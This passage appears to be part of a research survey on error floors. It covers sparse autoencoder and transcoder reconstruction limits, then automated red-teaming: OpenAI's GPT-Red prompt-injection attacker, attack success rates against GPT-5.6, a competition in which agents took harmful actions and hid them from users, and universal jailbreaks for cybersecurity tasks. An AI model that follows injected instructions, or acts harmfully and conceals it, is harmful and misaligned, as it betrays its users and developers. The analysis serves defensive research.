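The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, the percentage of the damage from setting the activations to zero that the reconstruction avoids. Zeroing a whole layer is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well.

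With k fixed, widening the dictionary smoothly lowered both the reconstruction error and the damage to predictions. In other comparisons, lower reconstruction error does not always mean less damage. In GPT-2 small, the first token of a text was unusually easy to reconstruct, yet replacing its activation did more harm at many layers than replacing those of other tokens. Zaher and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a reconstruction can raise a model's loss several times more than a random change of the same size. Squared error weights every direction in the activation equally, although some directions affect the model's output much more than others. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) therefore recommends judging reconstruction, sparsity, the ability to tell concepts apart, and the effect on predictions separately.

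Wider dictionaries did help with some tests of interpretability. Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single dictionary entry could do each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a review. In GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally did better. Their entries were also easier to explain with short patterns of words. But these tests cover concepts the researchers already had in mind, so they are weak evidence of whether a dictionary would reveal something an auditor did not know to look for.

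### Transcoders and other newer methods

Researchers have since moved towards methods that describe a model's computations as well as its activations. A transcoder uses a sparse dictionary to predict the output of one of the model's processing blocks from that block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry that reads the activation at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later layers. This lets researchers trace how one entry influences another as the model produces an answer.

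These methods also leave a large error. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic. The error was about 11.5% with 10 million entries on a small 18-layer model. It was 21.7% with 30 million entries on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, even though more entries were active per token (235 on average, against 88). These percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because a transcoder reconstructs the outputs of processing blocks and not the whole activation.

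Errors also build up from layer to layer. When the transcoder replaced all of the small model's blocks, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, excluding tokens that the original model predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence. To study a particular prompt, the Anthropic team therefore adds the part the transcoder misses back in at every layer, as "error nodes". The combined system then reproduces the original's output exactly, but any influence that passes through an error node remains unexplained.

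More entries helped with most of this, though with diminishing returns. The share of matching tokens rose, the explained share of each computation grew, and AI graders found the entries easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also trained larger dictionaries for longer, so these gains are not due to width alone. In one important test, however, larger dictionaries did worse. The team changed an entry's strength and compared the effects in the transcoder-based system with those in the original model. The effects diverged over successive layers, and the errors in their size were greater with larger dictionaries. An auditor who wants to predict an intervention's effects could therefore be worse off with a dictionary that has a lower reconstruction error.

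*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar remainder for cross-layer transcoders trained on Qwen3-8B, an open 36-layer model from Alibaba. With 10 active entries in every layer, the transcoder left 27.6% of the variance unexplained on average, and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. When the same 360 entries could be divided among the layers as needed, the average fell to 27.1%, so differences in difficulty between layers explain only a little of the error.

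Zhuo and colleagues found that error fell as they widened the dictionary, following a power law with an exponent of 0.16. Their formula had no constant term. If that trend continued, about 75 times as many entries would halve the error. But they varied the width only fourfold, from 8,192 to 32,768 entries per layer. Over the same range, OpenAI's formula for k = 32 has a floor of 0.20 but departs by only about 0.15% from a straight line on logarithmic axes, which is the shape of a power law with no floor. The Qwen results are therefore compatible with either a large floor or no floor.

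As with sparse autoencoders, a lower error does not guarantee a better explanation. In the same experiments, an older type of transcoder had the highest error, at 32.2%, but ranked second of four at tracing influence from the prompt to the answer along paths that avoid error nodes. It used more active entries, so the influence had more paths to follow. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders changed a model's predictions substantially more than simplified versions of the model's own neurons did, including some with a higher reconstruction error.

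A transcoder can match a model's behaviour while misrepresenting how the model reaches its outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial model that computes logical functions in several known steps. The transcoder replaced these steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, which the usual pressure towards fewer active entries encouraged. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the same problem in real language models.

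Changing the training goal may help more than widening the dictionary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes VPD, a method that breaks down a model's parameters instead of its activations. VPD achieved a better balance of accuracy and sparsity than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on reconstruction error. But VPD was trained to preserve the whole model's output, whereas the transcoders were trained to match each layer separately. According to the paper, this difference may account for part of the advantage.

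At a fixed sparsity level, widening a sparse autoencoder's dictionary reduces its error only down to a floor. A curve fitted to results from one layer of GPT-4 at k = 32 gives a floor of about 20% of the variance. Later fits to six layers of Gemma 2 mostly favour a floor too, but undertrained dictionaries weaken that evidence. The constant probably represents error that shrinks extremely slowly, which makes little practical difference to a developer with a limited budget. Using more dictionary entries at once lowers the floor slightly but makes the description harder to read. Training a decomposition to preserve the model's output is more promising, because it targets the errors that affect what the model does.

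## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Adding entries to an autoencoder's dictionary will eventually fix reconstruction error caused by concepts that have no entry, but it may help very little when the model represents a concept in a form that a short sum of entries fits badly. The constant in a fitted scaling law doesn't distinguish these two kinds of error, so several teams have examined the error itself.

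### Three parts of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied public autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. "Dark matter" is their field's nickname for the unexplained part of the activations. They collected about 247,000 activations, computed the error x − x̂ for each one, and split it as follows:

1. Find the single matrix B for which B·x comes closest to the error across all activations. The part of the error that B·x predicts is linear, and the rest is the nonlinear error.
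2. Repeat this for wider dictionaries and extrapolate both parts.
3. Attribute the linear part that disappears with width to absent features, which are concepts that the model represents but the dictionary does not yet contain. The linear part that remains keeps the name "linear error".

Suppose the model represents thunderstorms along one direction and the autoencoder's dictionary has no entry for them. The autoencoder drops that component from every activation x, and a matrix that projects x onto the same direction can restore it. But if the dictionary has an entry for thunderstorms and the autoencoder gives it the wrong strength, the error depends on which other entries were competing with it, so no single matrix can predict the error well.

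The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and less for wider dictionaries. At a middle layer of each Gemma model, with sparsity held fixed, the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as the dictionary grew. Nearly all of the reduction in error came from the linear part. At four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but those layers had too few autoencoders for a firm conclusion.

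Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the total error, and it levelled off above the nonlinear error. If both trends continued, an infinitely wide dictionary would leave some linear error as well as nonlinear error. Both extrapolations are based on a few widths from the same Gemma collection, whose widest dictionaries were undertrained.

The nonlinear error was also somewhat harder for a new autoencoder to describe. One trained only on the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, while one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% and produced slightly less interpretable dictionary entries. An auditor could not ignore the nonlinear error as harmless noise, because both kinds of error damaged the model's text predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

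#### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

The encoder could well be a source of the error, because it has to choose the dictionary entries in one quick step. Engels and colleagues replaced it with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds up the set of active entries separately for each activation, while keeping the dictionary and the number of active entries the same. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error barely changed.

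They then tried to predict the error from the reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. In the one autoencoder they tested, each reconstruction explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. This could help researchers who trace computations from layer to layer, but it leaves most of the error unexplained.

They tentatively attribute most of the nonlinear error to mistakes the autoencoder makes when it represents concepts it has already learned. To check whether their split could detect such mistakes, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions as artificial activations, since they knew exactly which entries those contained. Noise added to the autoencoder's output showed up mainly as nonlinear error (correlation 0.90), while noise added to its input showed up mainly as the linear error that remains at large widths (correlation 0.98).

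This supports the explanation, with two reservations. The same check gave misleading results on artificial activations built from random directions. Gradient pursuit, a better encoder, should also have removed some of the introduced error, but it removed almost none. Either it still chose poor combinations of dictionary entries, or the entries themselves fit the model's concepts badly.

### One direction can hide the rest

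The unexplained share depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In many language models, a few activation values are enormous, and 70% to 99.9% of a middle layer's variance lies along a single direction. An autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which gives it a high score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

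If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and its own error is negligible, the error in the other directions is 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. If w is 90%, a reported error of 2% would mean an error of 20% in those other directions. Error floors reported for different models or layers are therefore hard to compare unless researchers treat the dominant direction the same way.

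The dominant direction also makes training worse. Delisle and Tan removed it before training and added it back to the finished reconstruction. At the same sparsity, the error in the other directions fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested. About a third of Qwen's error in those directions came from a fixable flaw in the training set-up. They used only one dictionary width per model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lowered the error floor or only the reducible error.

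Autoencoders with equal error can also produce different descriptions. Among autoencoders trained for GPT-2 from different random starting points, on average only 6% of the 50 most important entries in one dictionary had a close match in another. Penalizing large entry strengths raised this to 95% and changed the error by less than 1%.

### Features that form curved surfaces

A sparse autoencoder treats each concept as a direction with variable strength. This suits a concept that is more or less present, but many concepts have internal structure. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday, for example, so the days of the week form a loop. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted such concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The days lay around a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually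 moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

Researchers call these shapes feature manifolds, where a manifold is a smooth surface with any number of dimensions. A dictionary can describe a circle, for example, in two ways. It can reach every point with four entries, one for each direction along the two axes of the circle's plane. Each axis gets two entries because strengths can't be negative. Or the dictionary can tile the circle with entries that each cover a short arc.

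A sparse autoencoder can use up its dictionary by tiling, which means spending many entries on small pieces of one continuous feature. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. The training loss, which combined the reconstruction error with a penalty on active entries, kept falling slightly as the autoencoders divided the circle into more arcs. A large autoencoder might therefore reduce its loss more by dividing a common surface more finely than by learning a rare concept.

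Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocating N entries among features. They assume that the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that n entries spent on one feature leave a loss of n^(−β) for it. The best allocation then depends on which exponent is larger:

| | Features found | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| β greater than α | proportional to N | proportional to N^(−α) |
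| β less than α | proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) | proportional to N^(−β) |

If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, a dictionary ten times wider finds about five times as many features, and its loss falls by 11%. On a graph, the loss would look almost exactly like a floor. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a surface and every other feature needed one entry, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found 3 million features and used the other 97 million entries on that surface.

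It is unclear whether this happens in real autoencoders. β was indeed about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could be strongly or weakly present, the loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension, so more tiles would not reduce it. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against the problem arising. They also found few near-duplicate entries in the Gemma dictionaries they examined, although fine tiling should produce many.

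The Llama experiments suggest something between the two descriptions. Bhalla and colleagues tested five autoencoder designs, and each needed far more entries to reconstruct a curved feature than the feature has dimensions. Many of those entries overlapped. When the feature represented calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Entries that share a surface need not point in similar directions, so the shortage of near-duplicates in Gemma is weak evidence against tiling. The experiments show that autoencoders use extra entries on curved features, but they don't show how many rarer concepts the autoencoders miss as a result.

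### Curvature and dimension across 68 layers

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher and colleagues) examines 844 public Gemma 2 autoencoders to see whether the shape of a layer's activations explains how well a dictionary can reconstruct them. The problem is like covering a curved roof with flat tiles. Each tile touches the roof near its middle and leaves a gap at its edges. Smaller tiles leave smaller gaps, but covering the roof takes more of them.

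The roof's intrinsic dimension is two, because two numbers, such as the distances along and across it, are enough to specify any position on it. A set of activations can have a much higher intrinsic dimension. At the six layers the team studied most closely, it was about 15 to 26. Curvature is how quickly the surface bends away from a flat tile.

The team estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours. These two distances become more similar as the dimension rises. To estimate curvature, they fitted a flat patch to an activation's 30 nearest neighbours and another to its 200 nearest. The larger patch fits about as well as the smaller one if the surface is flat, but misses more of the variation if the surface is curved. They measured the shape on one set of texts and the reconstruction error on another.

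#### The two-stage analysis

In the first stage, they fitted a scaling law to each of the 68 layers to get an exponent for how quickly error fell with dictionary width when 50 entries were active. Most layers had dictionaries of only two widths, so the formula had to leave out an error floor. In the second stage, they tested how well the shape of the activations predicted the exponents.

Curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the 2-billion-parameter model and 93% in the 9-billion-parameter one. This fit is less impressive than it looks, because curvature and the exponent both change gradually from the first layer to the last, and any two smooth trends can match well.

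A harder test was to predict layers that were not used to fit the regression. The team divided each model into four blocks of consecutive layers and predicted each block from the others, leaving out the layers next to the predicted block. The table gives R² on the held-out layers. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

| Predictor | 2-billion-parameter model | 9-billion-parameter model |
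|---|---|---|
| Best formula using only the layer's depth | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

This is good evidence that the shape of the activations carries information that depth alone does not, but weaker evidence that shape affects the exponents. Shape no longer predicted the remaining variation in the exponents after the researchers removed a flexible trend with depth. A regression fitted to either model also predicted the other well, but the two models belong to the same family and may share features that other models lack.

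The exponents do not directly measure a floor. The formula left out the constant, so a higher floor would show up as a lower exponent, and curvature might predict the exponent because it raises the floor. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model. Within each model, layers with higher curvature and dimension had higher floors. Random orderings would produce this pattern in both models one time in 36. This suggests a link, but curvature and dimension rose together at these layers, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

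#### The experiment on synthetic surfaces

To separate the suspected causes, the team varied each one directly. They generated 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16 and independently chosen curvature. Thirteen were flat. They then trained autoencoders with 256 to 4,096 entries, 32 of them active. They used the same stopping rule at every width, which avoided the uneven training of the Gemma dictionaries.

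| | Explained by dimension alone | Explained by curvature alone | Explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error fell with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error with 4,096 entries | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Dimension mainly determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary widened, while the error left by the widest dictionary depended mostly on curvature. The flat surfaces had an error below 0.002%.

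These percentages come from the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions. A surface with d dimensions can bend into at most d(d + 1)/2 further directions, so d + d(d + 1)/2 active entries are enough to cover the surface and its main bends. A six-dimensional surface needs at most 27 entries, which fits within the 32 active entries, so its bending does not limit the reconstruction. A seven-dimensional surface can need 35, which is more than the 32 available.

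### Whether curvature creates a floor

Zaher and colleagues argue that a curved surface leaves some error at any dictionary width if too few entries are active, though they do not equate the error of their widest dictionary with that of an infinitely wide one. The picture of the roof suggests instead that the error would disappear with enough width, because the gap at the edge of a tile grows with the square of the tile's width and so shrinks to zero as the tiles get smaller.

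A rough calculation shows how slowly this could happen. Halving the width of every tile divides the gap by four and the squared error by 16, but it takes 2^d times as many tiles to cover a surface with d dimensions. If c is the curvature and n the number of tiles, the squared error is therefore roughly proportional to

c²·n^(−4/d)

On a two-dimensional surface, using four times as many tiles reduces the squared error by a factor of 16. On a 20-dimensional surface, the same reduction takes about a million times as many tiles, and even halving the squared error takes 32 times as many.

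In this formula, dimension sets the exponent and curvature sets the size of the error at any given width. The synthetic experiment showed the same pattern, so its results are what one would expect if there were no floor. Real activations combine several features at once, so the calculation is only a guide, but it shows that curvature can make a large error very persistent without making it permanent.

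A more direct solution would be to allow more active entries. At the six closely studied Gemma layers, covering every possible bend would take between 135 and 377 active entries, compared with the 50 used in the main analysis. Descriptions that long would be much harder for an auditor to read, and they can also scatter a concept across more entries. When Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial activations containing 48 known shapes, small groups of entries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active. With many more active, the shapes were spread across redundant entries, and each entry became less specific.

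### Alternatives to sparse linear dictionaries

If a method that represents curves directly reached a lower floor with an equally short description, that would show that the old floor came from using flat pieces. Researchers proposed several such methods in 2026:

- *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) arranges entries in blocks. Only a few blocks can be active, but the entries inside an active block can combine freely, so one block could hold the whole colour surface.
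- *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) replaces single directions with quadratic functions of the activation. These can combine into curved shapes such as ellipsoids, whereas ordinary entries only ever span a flat space.
- *PolySAE* (2026) keeps the ordinary encoder but lets active entries interact in the decoder. For example, entries for "coffee" and "star" could together produce a separate direction for "Starbucks".

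More flexible geometry does not guarantee a lower error. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that divides the activations into regions and gives each region its own flat patch. Ordinary sparse autoencoders had a lower reconstruction error than this method in every setting tested. They can combine their dictionary entries in new ways for each activation, while the regional method is limited to the regions it has already learned and fits unfamiliar activations badly.

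That result counts against one alternative, which also used flat patches. A convincing test of a curved method would require equal description lengths across methods, dictionaries all trained to convergence, and a wide range of dictionary widths.

Some of the benefit of these methods may be available without retraining. Bhalla and colleagues grouped the entries of an existing autoencoder by which ones tended to activate together or exclude each other. The groups recovered the surfaces for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific writing. Grouping does not change the reconstruction error, but it could help an auditor recognise a concept that no single entry describes. The researchers consider it an unreliable workaround because many entries respond to several unrelated things.

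At a fixed sparsity level, the error of sparse autoencoders appears to approach a floor as their dictionaries get wider. Nonlinear error hardly changed with width at the middle layers of two Gemma models, and curves fitted at six layers also had error floors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a fitted constant does not prove a limit for every method. Some of the remaining error comes from how developers train autoencoders, as the Qwen result shows, and much of the rest probably comes from approximating curved features with flat pieces. The error from this approximation is unlikely to have a strict floor even for sparse linear dictionaries, but widening them may reduce it too slowly to be practical. Treating dominant directions separately has already lowered the error by a third in one model and slightly in others. Representing a curved feature as one unit might lower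 it further, but the evidence for that is still limited.

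## Automated red-teaming and the attacks that remain

Attackers can change their methods, so a model under attack faces no fixed test, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which has the same activations to describe however good it gets. Two quantities could therefore level off in automated red-teaming. One is the share of a model's existing failures that a red-teamer finds as it searches for longer. The other is the failure rate that remains after developers train the model on the failures it found.

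Suppose a model has 100 separate weaknesses, and the red-teamer will never find more than 80 of them. If training fixes all 80, the red-teamer's attack success rate falls to zero while 20 weaknesses remain. If training fixes only 70, the success rate levels off above zero while 30 remain. In neither case does the measured rate show how many weaknesses remain. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own training method, which starts from the misbehaviour of a single, deliberately misaligned model and so covers only the kinds of failure that model shows.

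### Training the attacker and the defenders together

GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, mainly searches for prompt injections, which are instructions that trick a model into disobeying its developer or user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes earlier red-teaming of the company's browser agent that also relied on reinforcement learning. For GPT-Red, OpenAI trained the attacker and a varied group of defender models at the same time. Each round has four steps:

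1. The program picks a task and a defender, and chooses one piece of content that the attacker may change.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, looks at the results, and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything that a real attacker could not reach.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works. The defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the user's task.

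OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as in the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. That makes this the largest safety training run any developer has publicly described.

One OpenAI experiment shows how a fixed attacker can reach a plateau. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten test tasks, with the same tools and three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks as it used more tokens. A tester who used only GPT-5.5 might have concluded that more searching was pointless. Ten tasks are too few to estimate an error floor, but the results show that the plateau came from GPT-5.5's limits as an attacker.

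In a smaller experiment, defenders also became more robust, and did so faster, when the attacker learned alongside them than when it was fixed. Attackers that trained against a single defender, rather than a variety of them, often settled on a narrow group of attacks. An attacker can therefore stop finding new weaknesses because training has narrowed its attacks, as well as because it lacks ability.

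### What still works against GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which made some kinds of attack much less successful. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered one kind that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that it succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family.

The results on other tests vary widely. The table combines figures from OpenAI's paper, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

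| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| Known attacks in content from connected apps | 100% |
| Stronger known attacks in search results and function calls | 91% |
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | 100% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in that competition's scenarios | 96% |
| Strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI kept out of training | Just above 50% to 89% |

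The 96% in the fourth row corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.77% per attempt for Sol. The two smaller models in the family had slightly lower rates, at 3.32% and 2.94%. OpenAI ran this test without the additional protections on its deployed models, so the rates against a real product should be lower.

The last row looks much worse partly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks. It ranked some of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. The 96% covers every attempt GPT-Red made, including its failures. The two figures are therefore compatible, but neither is the failure rate users would experience.

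Some of the remaining error comes from the tests. OpenAI warns that wrong labels, ambiguous cases and faulty rewards sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. Only one of the human-written attacks appeared to succeed, and a human reviewer found that the automatic grader had misjudged it. All the remaining error on that test was therefore grading error, similar to the error that invalid pictures cause in tests of image robustness. It is unclear how much of the shortfall in the last row has the same cause.

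GPT-Red's attack success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6. But these models differ in many ways besides their adversarial training, so the series isn't a scaling curve and can't show whether the rate is approaching a floor.

### What a 4% rate means

Models with the same 4% attack success rate per attempt can have very different levels of security. Each column of the table describes a hypothetical model with that average rate, and the entries give the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works.

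| Independent attempts per scenario | Every scenario fails 4% of the time | 4% of scenarios always fail and the rest never do | Rates vary between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 4% | 26% |
| 50 | 87% | 4% | 56% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 4% | 89% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 4% | 97% |

If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of succeeding in every scenario, an attacker who tries 50 times will succeed in about 87% of scenarios (1 − 0.96^50). The developer then has to lower the rate in every scenario or limit how often an attacker can try. If attacks always succeed in 4% of scenarios and never in the rest, more attempts don't raise the success rate, and the developer should find and fix the vulnerable scenarios.

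Real attackers also learn from their failures, so repeated attempts are more dangerous than the table suggests. In one of OpenAI's tests, an attacker that refined its attacks after seeing the results succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

A public competition gives some idea of how real failures vary between scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to attack 13 models. An attack usually counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

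Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios. The calculation is rough because participants chose where to attack, but it suggests that the successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios.

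The other 24 scenarios may not be safe. If the attempts were spread evenly, each scenario would have faced about 324, and one that fails 0.9% of the time would show no failures in that many attempts about one time in twenty.

For all 13 models, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. However, participants could reuse a successful attack with small changes, so this rise doesn't imply that they kept finding new weaknesses. One reused template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

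### How a spread of rates produces a power law

If each attack on a scenario succeeds with probability p, the chance that N independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. But across many scenarios, the share in which every attack fails often falls much more slowly, following a power law.

This happens because the easy scenarios fail first. After ten attempts, most of the surviving scenarios have low attack success rates, and after a thousand attempts the survivors' rates are lower still. Each scenario's chance of surviving still falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average increasingly depends on the scenarios that are hardest to attack.

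*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves when this gives a power law. For large N, the share of scenarios that survive N attempts is proportional to N^(−b) if the density of scenarios with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. In the last column of the table above, b is 0.5, so making ten times as many attempts cuts the surviving share to about a third, from 10.8% after 1,000 attempts to 3.4% after 10,000.

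The explanation was checked on 159 harmful requests to several leading models of the time. The curve for each request was exponential, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers broke through on every request within the allowed attempts, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

Researchers still dispute the exact shape. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes the spread of rates with a beta distribution, which gives a power law with a fixed exponent. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) tested five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and found that the exponent drifts as attempts increase. Using a formula that assumes a roughly log-normal spread, Biroli predicted results for 10,000 attempts from results for up to 100.

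Other researchers had reported that the curve eventually changes from a power law to an exponential. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of prompts in a test. After enough attempts, only the hardest prompt is left, and the curve for a single prompt is exponential.

A slow power law is easy to mistake for an error floor. A developer who saw attackers succeed in 89% of scenarios after 1,000 attempts and 97% after 10,000 might conclude the last 3% were secure. Biroli avoids this mistake by treating prompts that never failed as unresolved instead of assigning them a rate of zero. But the beta and log-normal formulas allow only rates above zero, so fitting them can't show whether any scenarios are secure. A formula could include a share of scenarios with a rate of exactly zero, but distinguishing zero from one in a million would take millions of attempts per scenario.

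### When attackers fall behind

Attack success can also fall because target models become more capable than their attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training to make them cooperate, and allowed up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

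They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. If m_A and m_T are the attacker's and the target's scores as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = ln(m_A/(1 − m_A)) − ln(m_T/(1 − m_T))

For a typical target, the attack success rate S, here the share of requests in which at least one attempt worked, followed

ln(S/(1 − S)) = 1.73δ − 0.79

This is an S-shaped curve with no floor. Panfilov and colleagues used it to forecast the success of a human red-teamer with an assumed score of 89.8%. The formula gives a success rate of 31% against a model with the same score, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 0.7% against one that scores 99%.

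A fixed attacker's success rate would therefore approach zero even if the target still had weaknesses that a better attacker could find. If attackers improved as fast as their targets, δ would stay at zero and the success rate would stay at 31%. On a graph, this would look like an error floor, but it would only show that attackers and targets were improving at the same rate.

Several findings suggest that general capability only partly predicts whether attacks succeed. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their capability scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also warned that specially trained attackers might not follow the trend. GPT-Red supports that warning because it started from GPT-5.5 but kept succeeding on tasks where GPT-5.5 had stalled.

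In the public competition, models with higher scores on a science test were only slightly harder to attack. The correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, yet their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by how much compute an attacker needs, also reports that the benefits of model size vary with the type of attack. The capability-gap curve is therefore best understood as describing untrained attackers that imitate human red-teamers.

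### Why a plateau against one attacker is weak evidence

A model that resists almost all attacks from one attacker can still be very vulnerable to another. Human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of the competition's scenarios, while GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. GPT-5.6 later resisted every human-written attack in the set, but about 4% of GPT-Red's new attempts still worked.

Dziemian and colleagues found the same problem when they took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested Opus 4.5 only with those attacks would have measured a failure rate of zero. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.

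Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden, support the same conclusion. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. With the best jailbreak the search found, the model solved 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

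The UK government's AI Security Institute nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. Its testers had more information about the safeguards than real attackers would have, and OpenAI has since worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported. The institute expects further testing to find similar ones, and OpenAI thinks any model probably has some.

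### Whether training can remove a behaviour completely

There are some theoretical reasons to think that a failure rate can never reach zero. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that common training methods only change the probabilities of a model's responses, so a harmful response that was possible before training remains possible afterwards.

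Suppose harmful responses make up a share h of a model's output, and training multiplies their weight relative to other responses by w. Their new share is

wh / (wh + 1 − h)

The new share is above zero for every positive w, but it need not have a floor above zero. If h is 5% and w is one in a million, the new share is about 5 in 100 million. As long as more training keeps shrinking w, the error approaches zero without reaching it. The argument rules out perfect safety after a finite amount of training, but not continued progress.

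Dutt and colleagues also put filters around existing models and allowed the filters increasing numbers of queries. The rate of harmful responses fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. This is weak evidence of a permanent limit because the study used keywords to identify harmful responses, so it could have counted a response warning about an attack as a failure. The models also stayed fixed, so any floor would apply to filtering compute, not training.

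Even a tiny probability of harmful behaviour matters if an attacker can raise it. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) cites a 2023 argument that for any behaviour with a probability above zero, some prompts make it more likely. But such prompts may be too hard for an attacker to find.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some models can receive harmful instructions that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent prompts. The proof relies on specially built models, such as ones that share a secret key with the attacker, so it may not apply to ordinary models. According to the paper, though, experiments have found qualitatively similar behaviour in current models. The proof concerns filters that inspect prompts, so it doesn't show what training the model itself could achieve.

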